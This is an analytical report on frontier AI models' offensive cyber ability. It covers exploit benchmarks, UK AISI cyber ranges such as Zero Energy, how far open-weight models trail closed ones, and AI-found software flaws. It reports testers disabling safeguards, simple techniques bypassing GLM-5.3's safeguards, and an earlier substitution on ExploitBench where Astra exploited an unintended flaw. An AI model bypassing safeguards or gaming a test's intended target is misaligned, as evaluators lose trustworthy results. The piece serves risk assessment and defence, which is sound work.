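To reduce contamination, OpenAI built its own version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, according to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

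The fall from 100% to 39% does not mean that contamination accounted for 61 points. The new version differs from the original in at least three other ways:

- It requires exploits that work in official releases of Chrome, while the original tests V8 outside the full browser.
- Some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules, so the highest achievable score may be below 100%.
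- The scoring seems to be stricter. Since 39.0% of 20 is 7.8, the score cannot be a simple count of flaws exploited, and it is probably an average over repeated attempts instead of the best of five.

Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, a larger proportional drop than Astra's. The new version is clearly harder for both models, and the published figures are not enough to work out how much of either drop contamination caused.

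Sol's 5.5% understates its ability. OpenAI explains that the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, or rounds of thinking and acting, held the model back, and that Sol scored 11.5% under looser limits. Astra's score is about three and a half times that figure, instead of seven times Sol's original score. That ratio is still far larger than on the original version of the benchmark, where Sol's 78.5% left Astra little room to score higher.

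The same two models also took several other tests. OpenAI describes ExploitGym as a set of 869 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, with no credit for partial progress. An AI judge must also confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw, which rules out the kind of substitution Astra made on ExploitBench. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in large JavaScript engines. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering on programs written privately to avoid contamination. Sandbox Bench is an internal set of 22 challenges, all but one of which involve zero-days.

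| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 21.5 |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 5.5% (11.5% with looser limits) | 39.0% | 33.5 (27.5) |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 12.1 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% | 6.3 |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | 32.1 |
| Sandbox Bench | 4.5% | 45.5% | 41.0 |

Astra is ahead on every test, which is solid evidence that it is the better model at security tasks of this kind. The size of its lead depends almost entirely on the test. ExploitGym is the most useful public set for comparing future models, because more than half of its tasks remain unsolved and success is hard to fake. SRE-Bench is new to OpenAI's system cards but already close to saturation, since Astra solved 99.2% of its tasks within four attempts.

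### When testers replace the tasks

Once models score near the maximum on a test, testers have to switch to a harder one, which interrupts the record of scores. OpenAI used CVE-Bench and the internal capture-the-flag set, among other tests, to judge whether a model had reached its High level. It had retired both by the time it published its case that Astra had reached Critical, so neither provides a continuous series of scores from the High judgment to the Critical one.

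Two percentages from different documents may also not be comparable even when the benchmark has the same name, because its tasks, scoring or software may have been changed for sensible reasons. OpenAI ran the May 2026 version of SEC-bench Pro, which has 183 vulnerabilities, while *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) now describes 344, including some in the Linux kernel. OpenAI also changed the grading after it found that the public grader did not always identify which flaw a model had triggered. ExploitGym had 898 tasks when Lee and Brumley described it in May and 869 in the version OpenAI used. Even on ExploitBench, OpenAI adjusted the scoring and the software between the Sol and Astra system cards, which raised scores slightly.

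The usual way to connect scores on old and new tests is to run an older model on the new tasks, as OpenAI did with Sol. This links the two sets of scores only if the older model was also run on the retired test and neither test is too easy or too hard for the models involved. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, for example, so its lead over Sol could be small or enormous. A long-run trend built from such links would also depend heavily on which tests the researcher chose, because Astra's lead ranges from 6 points on SEC-bench Pro to 41 on Sandbox Bench. A more reliable link would require running many older models on each new set, with the same token budget and scaffold, before the old set saturates. That is expensive, and a developer about to release a model has little reason to pay to retest models it has already replaced.

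## Attacks on simulated company networks

Most of the task sets that models have saturated test one skill at a time. Taking over a company's network requires using many skills in the right order, over hours or days, and adapting when a step fails. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whether models can do this. In April 2026 AISI reported that a model had, for the first time, completed one of its ranges from start to finish. That range simulated a small, weakly protected network. In December AISI reported that two models had solved a better protected network in every run that finished.

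### What a range adds to single tasks

On a range, a model gets a goal and a starting point, then works without human help. It has to explore the network, choose which machine to try next, apply what it learns on one machine to others, and change its plan when something doesn't work. Models that are good at single tasks have often been bad at this. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a test built from whole attack scenarios, describes models that did well on individual tasks but failed to put them in sequence, follow an operation that branched, or fix their own errors.

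Testing single tasks seems more likely to overestimate the risk from the models Irregular describes, since they can do the parts of an attack but can't combine them. Irregular concludes that it underestimates the risk. That would happen if later models learned to combine tasks while their single-task scores hardly changed. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview were in the same top group on AISI's apprentice-level tasks, but only Mythos Preview completed a range.

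Long attacks are hard because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. If a model succeeds at each step with probability $p$, and any failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. With a 90% chance at each of 32 steps, that is about 3%. If the model instead notices every failure and gets one more try at the step, its chance at each step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing all 32 rises to about 72%. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another. Still, a model could become much better at attacking networks just by recovering from its mistakes, without learning any new hacking techniques.

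### AISI's five ranges

AISI started with adapted versions of public capture-the-flag puzzles, then built its own ranges. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, it did so because the puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and they poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI has since reported results on five ranges.

| Range | Simulated network | Protection |
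|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network, with 32 steps from first exploration to full takeover | Weak, with a planted route |
| Cooling Tower | Ordinary IT together with the systems that control industrial equipment | Undefended, with a planted route |
| Doing Life | A small company network | Basic protections, such as antivirus on every machine |
| Doing Life, harder version | A more difficult version of the same network | Basic protections |
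| Zero Energy | The IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research | Many standard defensive practices, with no planted route |

A planted route is a set of weaknesses that the designers deliberately leave in a network. It guarantees that an attack is possible and lets the testers measure how far each model gets. It also makes the network easier to attack than one whose owners have tried to remove every weakness they could find. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower therefore mainly test whether a model can complete a long attack at all. The two versions of Doing Life test whether basic protections stop the attack. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that these protections include disabling weaker login methods. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy is meant to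 test whether a model can find and exploit a route that nobody put there intentionally.

### The first completions

AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed it.

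Mythos Preview's results varied widely between attempts. Its three complete attempts account for 96 steps, so the seven failed ones averaged only about 18, barely more than the average attempt by Opus 4.6. Most of its lead came from the three complete ones. For an attacker who can try again, the change from never succeeding to succeeding three times in ten is much more important than the moderate rise in average steps.

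Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, except that AISI limited two of the older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to 10 million. The lower limit may have reduced their averages, making later improvement look somewhat larger than it was. Mythos Preview was still improving up to the 100 million limit, so a higher one would probably have produced more completions.

The version of Mythos Preview that AISI first tested could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is almost no evidence about whether it could attack industrial systems.

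AISI concluded from these results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had some access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The ranges had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, because it expected that undefended networks would soon be so easy that they would not distinguish between the best models. RAND, a US research organisation, also calls for tests that include active defenders in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

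### Two versions of one model

The newer version of Mythos Preview in AISI's time-horizon results was a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. According to AISI, it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the older checkpoint.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. The two checkpoints solved The Last Ones nine times between them. If they were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine successes by chance almost one time in five. A real improvement is the better explanation, though, because the newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower and AISI describes its hacking results as stronger in general.

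The improvement at each step need not have been large. Under the simple $p^n$ model, a 30% chance of completing 32 steps requires a success rate of 96.3% at each step, and a 60% chance requires 98.4%. That increase of about two percentage points doubles the number of completed attacks but would be hard to detect in a test of single steps.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in the April tests, but a later checkpoint of the same model completed it. A failure doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability to complete a range, because the same checkpoint may succeed with more tokens, and a later checkpoint may also succeed. The date of a first completion is therefore only the latest date at which the ability could have appeared. A developer that continues training a model after testing it also can't assume that its verdict still applies to the version it releases.

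### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises UK organisations on security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports the results from the hardest range. That range took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI worked on it with the security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The designers also used threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack the network and protecting it against those attacks.

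AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended.

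Because of the error, the models effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold inside the network, though they had no login credentials, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The runs therefore don't show whether either model could have broken in from outside. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold, partly because they show a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The error weakens that argument, since a complete attack includes breaking in.

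The error affects the comparison with The Last Ones less, because models also start with some access there. The two ranges differ in the protection inside the network and in whether a route was planted, and the error doesn't entirely remove either difference. A foothold also isn't an unusual advantage for an attacker. RAND observed one AI model building on the progress a different model had made against a system, which saved it time and money. The next attacker may have a similar advantage at a company that has only partly cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. AISI plans to separate the two abilities in the next version of Zero Energy, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

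The lack of defenders is a larger difference between the range and a real company. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for attacks and responding to them. The results therefore don't show whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access once someone noticed them, or done serious damage to a working business. A security team would have had almost two days to notice an attack at the pace of GPT-6 Astra's median run, and little more than five hours at the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest.

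The network was also smaller than most company networks. It had no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access. The small size could have made the test harder, because there were fewer ways in, or easier, because there was less to search.

The results also don't show what an ordinary customer could get from the models, because AISI had disabled the safeguards. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI says it then released the model with tighter safeguards for riskier security work and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access.

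GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all twelve runs, which puts its true success rate under these conditions above about 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, which never solved the range, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, didn't solve it either. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 solved Doing Life in 2 of 10 attempts and narrowly failed on the harder version, with results close to those of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

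CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) provides further evidence, quoting AISI's statement that the Astra models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research". The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This is a description of behaviour rather than a score, and ranges with a planted route may have given earlier models less reason to work this way. Still, the behaviour is consistent with models finding a route that the designers had not laid out for them.

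The jump from failing every attempt to succeeding every time is weaker evidence about the speed of progress, because a fairly modest gain in ability can produce it, as on other pass-or-fail tests. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference. Comparing the model's five hours with the five months that AISI spent on the range doesn't give a growth rate either, because AISI spent those months building and securing the network, and a human attacker might need far less time to get through it.

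Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so success rates can no longer distinguish them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was nearly two thirds lower than the other's, and its median cost was about 60% lower. Time and cost can still separate models that always solve a range, although cost also depends on what a developer charges for its model.

AISI had built Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The ability is also older than the December announcement, since OpenAI was already assessing GPT-6 Astra in August, four months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones. When a test takes five months to prepare, the best models may have been able to pass it for much of the time before it was ready.

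### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its response, Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the same day as AISI's results. Haigh argues that progress in frontier AI changes how every organisation should think about its risks. KBY Technologies summarises the practical advice as reassessing cyber risk, exposing fewer systems to the internet, and installing security updates within hours.

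Other tests give good support to the advice to update faster. GPT-6 Astra got its perfect score on ExploitBench when it was given descriptions of flaws and their fixes, which is roughly what an attacker has once the fix for an open-source program is public. If an organisation takes weeks to install a fix, attackers with a similar model have plenty of time to exploit the flaw.

Zero Energy provides weaker support for exposing fewer systems to the internet. That advice is sensible because it gives attackers fewer ways in, but because of the configuration error, the range never tested how the models would get in. The results tell us more about what happens after attackers get in, and they suggest that good preventive security may not be enough on its own.

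In April, AISI recommended basic security measures: regular updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. Zero Energy followed many standard practices but did not stop either Astra model. Mythos 5's low success rate on Doing Life suggests that basic protections make attacks harder for somewhat weaker models, which attackers are more likely to have. Against the strongest models, an organisation would also need people or systems that can detect an intruder and respond within hours. No published range result yet shows how well that would work against either Astra model.

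The NCSC expects openly released models to match today's best restricted ones in 2027, so organisations may not have long to prepare. Organisations can use the same kind of AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Over two weeks, AISI used a range of frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

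## How far openly released models trail the frontier

The time organisations have before attackers can freely use a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra depends largely on when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it without being monitored. Most estimates put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

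### Matching models and subtracting dates

Testers measure the lag by running an open-weight model and a series of closed models on the same tasks. The lag is the time between the release of the earliest closed model that the open one matches and the release of the open model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) applies this method to two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

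AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 of AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, in February. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months.

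That estimate leaves out DeepSeek V4-Pro's worst result. On a range called The Last Ones, the model didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new, so DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the frontier by more than seven months there. AISI gives its ranges less weight because it has only a few of them.

The gap has plausibly narrowed since 2025, but this is not well established because the old and new estimates overlap and the new one rests on two models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, also points out that AISI has not published the individual model results behind the older estimate.

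Several other groups have measured the lag in different ways. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, combines scores from several hacking benchmarks. The Lyptus study compared time horizons, and Clark reports the study's estimate for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the newer GLM-5.3 using an index of hacking ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. In *SoK* (2026), Lbath, Suri and colleagues fitted separate trends to the closed and open models that had set records on twelve security benchmarks since 2024, then measured the time gap between the trends.

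| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Lyptus | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Record-setting models since 2024 | About 8 months (5.4 to 10.0) |

The estimate by Lbath and colleagues depends least on any one pair of models, but it averages over almost three years, so it could miss a recent narrowing of the gap.

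The same lag means a bigger difference in ability when the frontier moves faster. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, closed models 4 to 7 months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. In the Lyptus study, the lag equals the doubling time since 2024, so GLM-5's horizon would be about half that of the best closed models.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

When AISI published its July estimate, it warned that the figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, partly repeated that jump. In the joint UK and US tests that NIST published, it averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It also completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts. The first model to complete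 them was Mythos Preview, which was three months older than Kimi K3. The lag was therefore five months by average result and three months by best attempt.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It completed none of the 41 in ExploitBench, while the best closed models completed 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output, as a possible explanation. If that is right, safeguards that make closed models refuse to write exploits would also lengthen the lag a little, because models trained on their output would have less to learn from.

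Other open-weight models soon did better than Kimi K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how its competitors' models are seen, but CAISI also placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier.

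AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares the two models on three new ranges, all better protected than The Last Ones. On Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 20 of the 23 steps, while Mythos 5 completed it twice and averaged 19. On the harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never got past step 21. Neither model solved Zero Energy in 12 attempts. AISI concluded that open models' lag behind the frontier had stayed roughly the same.

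Despite these similar scores, one model could be considerably better than the other, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Zero Energy adds little to the comparison because both models scored zero. The average steps are better evidence because they use every attempt, and they were close on both versions of Doing Life.

### How long access limits can work

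The safeguards a developer adds when a model passes a capability threshold, such as access limits and monitoring, apply only to that developer's models. Once someone else releases an equally capable model without such protections, attackers can use that one instead. Access limits on closed models can therefore keep a given level of ability from attackers for at most about as long as openly released models take to catch up.

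Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers through its own service about four and a half months later, on October 23. The weights were not available at launch, but Moonshot promised them by November 4 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI confirms that they came out in November. If Moonshot met that date, Anthropic's limits on Mythos 5 kept that level of ability on AISI's ranges out of freely downloadable models for about five months.

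The barrier was already weak in the last weeks of that period. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to customers, and the model did not refuse any of the tasks. Moonshot could still have watched for misuse and closed accounts, but it lost that control over anyone who downloaded the weights. According to Martin, each successful attack in AISI's tests cost about $42.

The same calculation gives a rough date for an open-weight equivalent of the Astra models. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put the equivalent between January and April 2027. This fits the NCSC's forecast of 2027. A lag of 10 months, the top of Lbath and colleagues' range, would move the date to July 2027.

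*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it expected other models to catch up and wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's partners used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models had "now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the Claude models with safeguards.

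In Commey's model, a head start protects people only if defenders have their protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute for the restricted AI model. After finding a flaw, defenders must still fix it and install the fix. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a fix for software on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. At that speed, a lead of four or five months would run out before many of the machines were safe, even if every fix were ready on the first day.

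Restricting access to the newest models still delays attackers, although some commentators conclude that it is no longer useful. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that governments and companies can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. That is probably true of any particular level of ability, but without restrictions, attackers would have the best models on the day of release. If developers keep protecting each new model, attackers who rely on open-weight models will stay behind by about the same lag, and defenders with approved access can keep working with something better. By the time open-weight models matched Mythos 5, for example, OpenAI had released a model that could solve a range that neither they nor Mythos 5 could.

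The limits also hold back defenders. Commey argues that well-funded attackers may steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, while a small company that does not qualify for a restricted programme has to wait. If attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction can delay the people it is meant to protect longer than it delays attackers. Nobody has measured either delay, so it is unclear how often this happens.

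In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the risk of being watched by the provider had helped keep attackers away from AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed that risk. If he is right, monitoring a closed model deters attackers even when its refusals are easy to get around, but the deterrent weakens as soon as a good enough open-weight model appears, even one that trails the frontier.

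### Where the measure can mislead

A model can match another on a benchmark and still be less useful in a real attack. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 did best on self-contained technical tasks. In multi-stage attack scenarios, it often got through the early stages but never finished a scenario. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was more reliable in such scenarios but had no verified successes in open-ended research on real targets. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 was further behind the frontier on cyber ranges (almost seven months) than on short tasks (four months).

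The measured lag is even longer on real software. Lbath and colleagues found that the first documented system that could find vulnerabilities without human help and was right most of the time dated to mid-2025. The first such system built on an open-weight model came about 10 months later. For systems as accurate as human experts, the lag was about 14 months. These figures are upper bounds, because a model may have an ability for months before anyone documents it. They are also sensitive to individual sources. Leaving out the earliest source at either end of the gap moves the 10-month figure to anywhere between 8 and 16 months.

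Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills may be unusually uneven. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking-related data before it released the weights, and Maier describes a deliberate reduction in the model's ability to write working exploits. The model matched Mythos 5 on the ranges, but AISI's December tests did not cover exploit development, so the match can't be assumed to extend to exploits. The lag there may be longer because Moonshot chose to weaken that skill, which another developer could choose not to do.

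The choice of comparison model can also change the estimated lag by months. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on hacking, which implies a lag of four months, but to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on overall ability, which implies six. Similarly, AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, with Mythos 5 on Doing Life gives a lag of four and a half months, but the lag would be six months if a closed model from April would have done as well. Contamination can make the lag look shorter on public benchmarks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI ran a private software test of its own and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

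Most comparisons give each model the same number of tokens, which overstates how far open-weight models trail for an attacker with a fixed budget. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repetition does not help with a step that the model can never complete. Attackers can also combine models. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, V4-Pro and the open-weight GLM-5.1 together matched Opus 4.7 on ten hacking scenarios, although AISI had found V4-Pro alone comparable only to the older Opus 4.5.

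Anyone who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which is more than many small groups can use unless they rent computing power. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 runs on eight chips. For a criminal with little money, the practical lag may last until someone releases a smaller model of similar ability.

Finally, each estimate measures how old a closed model was when an open one caught up with it, so it doesn't measure how long the current frontier will stay ahead. AISI has reported no open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy, so by early December the lag behind GPT-6 Astra on that range had reached three months and was still growing.

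## Security flaws found by AI in real software

Most benchmarks and cyber ranges test AI models on problems that people prepared for them. Models have also found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including web browsers and the programs that encrypt internet traffic. These discoveries are the best evidence that models' hacking ability extends to real software. They are weaker evidence of how fast that ability is growing, because the number of flaws found depends heavily on how hard people look.

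### From one flaw to several hundred

In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google's researchers had picked the recent code changes for the agent to examine. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day Google reported it, before it reached an official release. In August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. According to Google, the agent found and reproduced each flaw without help, and a human expert checked every report before it went to the maintainers.

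In the same month, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which the contestants' systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the systems found 54 of them, more than three quarters, and repaired 43. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37%. DARPA could calculate these percentages because it knew how many flaws it had planted. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, but as with any count of flaws in real software, nobody knows how many others they missed.

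On January 27, 2026, the OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, published fixes for 12 flaws. It credited researchers at AISLE, a security start-up that searches code with AI, with finding all 12. OpenSSL's maintainers confirmed the flaws, which is strong evidence that they were real. The maintainers rated one as high severity and most as low. The credits name people, so they don't show how much of the work the AI did alone.

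Nine days later Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Anthropic counted the flaws itself, and its staff and outside specialists checked the results. Firefox gives a better documented comparison, because Mozilla, which develops the browser, decides what to fix. According to the security company Recorded Future (2026), Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws after testing with Opus 4.6 and 271 identified by Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was clearly the better model, but these totals don't show that it was twelve times better, because they aren't adjusted for how much code each model searched or how much Mozilla spent.

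### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let selected organisations search for flaws with Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release generally. The project began with about 50 partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). The partners' total of more than 10,000 flaws is hard to check because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without announcing who found them, as *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German AI site KIberblick, points out. But some of the effect is visible from outside. Anthropic noted in an early update that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

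The open-source part of the work has a public record. Claude first lists candidates, which are suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce candidates, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some reports without this check, often because the maintainers have asked for everything.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, has a copy of the May 22 figures for reports and fixes. The other May figures come from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

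| | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Share of checked candidates that outside firms confirmed | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers fixed | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, which is the best-supported large count in the record. It is much smaller than the headline figure of 37,966 candidates because the firms had checked only 17% of them. Their 94.2% confirmation rate may not hold for the rest, since Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious. The rate also doesn't cover the 3,225 reports that went directly to maintainers, almost two thirds of all the reports.

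The amount of work people can do limits the whole process. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". People still have to report some of the flaws that the firms have confirmed.

### VulnCheck's criticism of the ledger

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with one coded entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. It reveals the details once maintainers have had time to prepare a fix. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity argues that the ledger falls far short of Anthropic's claims. Only 217 of its 7,349 entries were labelled "fixed", 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates to its total since then. *Anthropic's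 Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists the rest as 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared, but its published figures and definitions weaken part of the criticism. As KIberblick noticed, the dashboard counts 629 fixed flaws, including the 217. That total includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. By that count, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the reported flaws by November, but that was up from 6% in May, even though the number of reports had more than tripled.

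Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity also misreads these duplicates, taking them as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers, who then had to deal with the same flaw more than once.

The strongest criticism concerns the burden on maintainers. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl file-transfer project, received five findings that Anthropic regarded as confirmed. Hours of checking showed that only one was a vulnerability, and a minor one. By November, Anthropic had sent curl 45 more reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could examine, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. One project can't establish an error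 rate for all 680, but curl's results were much worse than a 94.2% confirmation rate would suggest.

The severity ratings may also be too high. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic said it had identified "thousands" of further flaws of high or critical severity. KIberblick mentions a VulnCheck analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck has a commercial interest in this debate, but Anthropic itself acknowledges that some maintainers find its ratings too high.

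### The totals for 2026

Security researchers record publicly known flaws in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. At the same daily rate, CVE.ICU's count would reach about 112,000 by the end of the year, 2.3 times the 2025 total.

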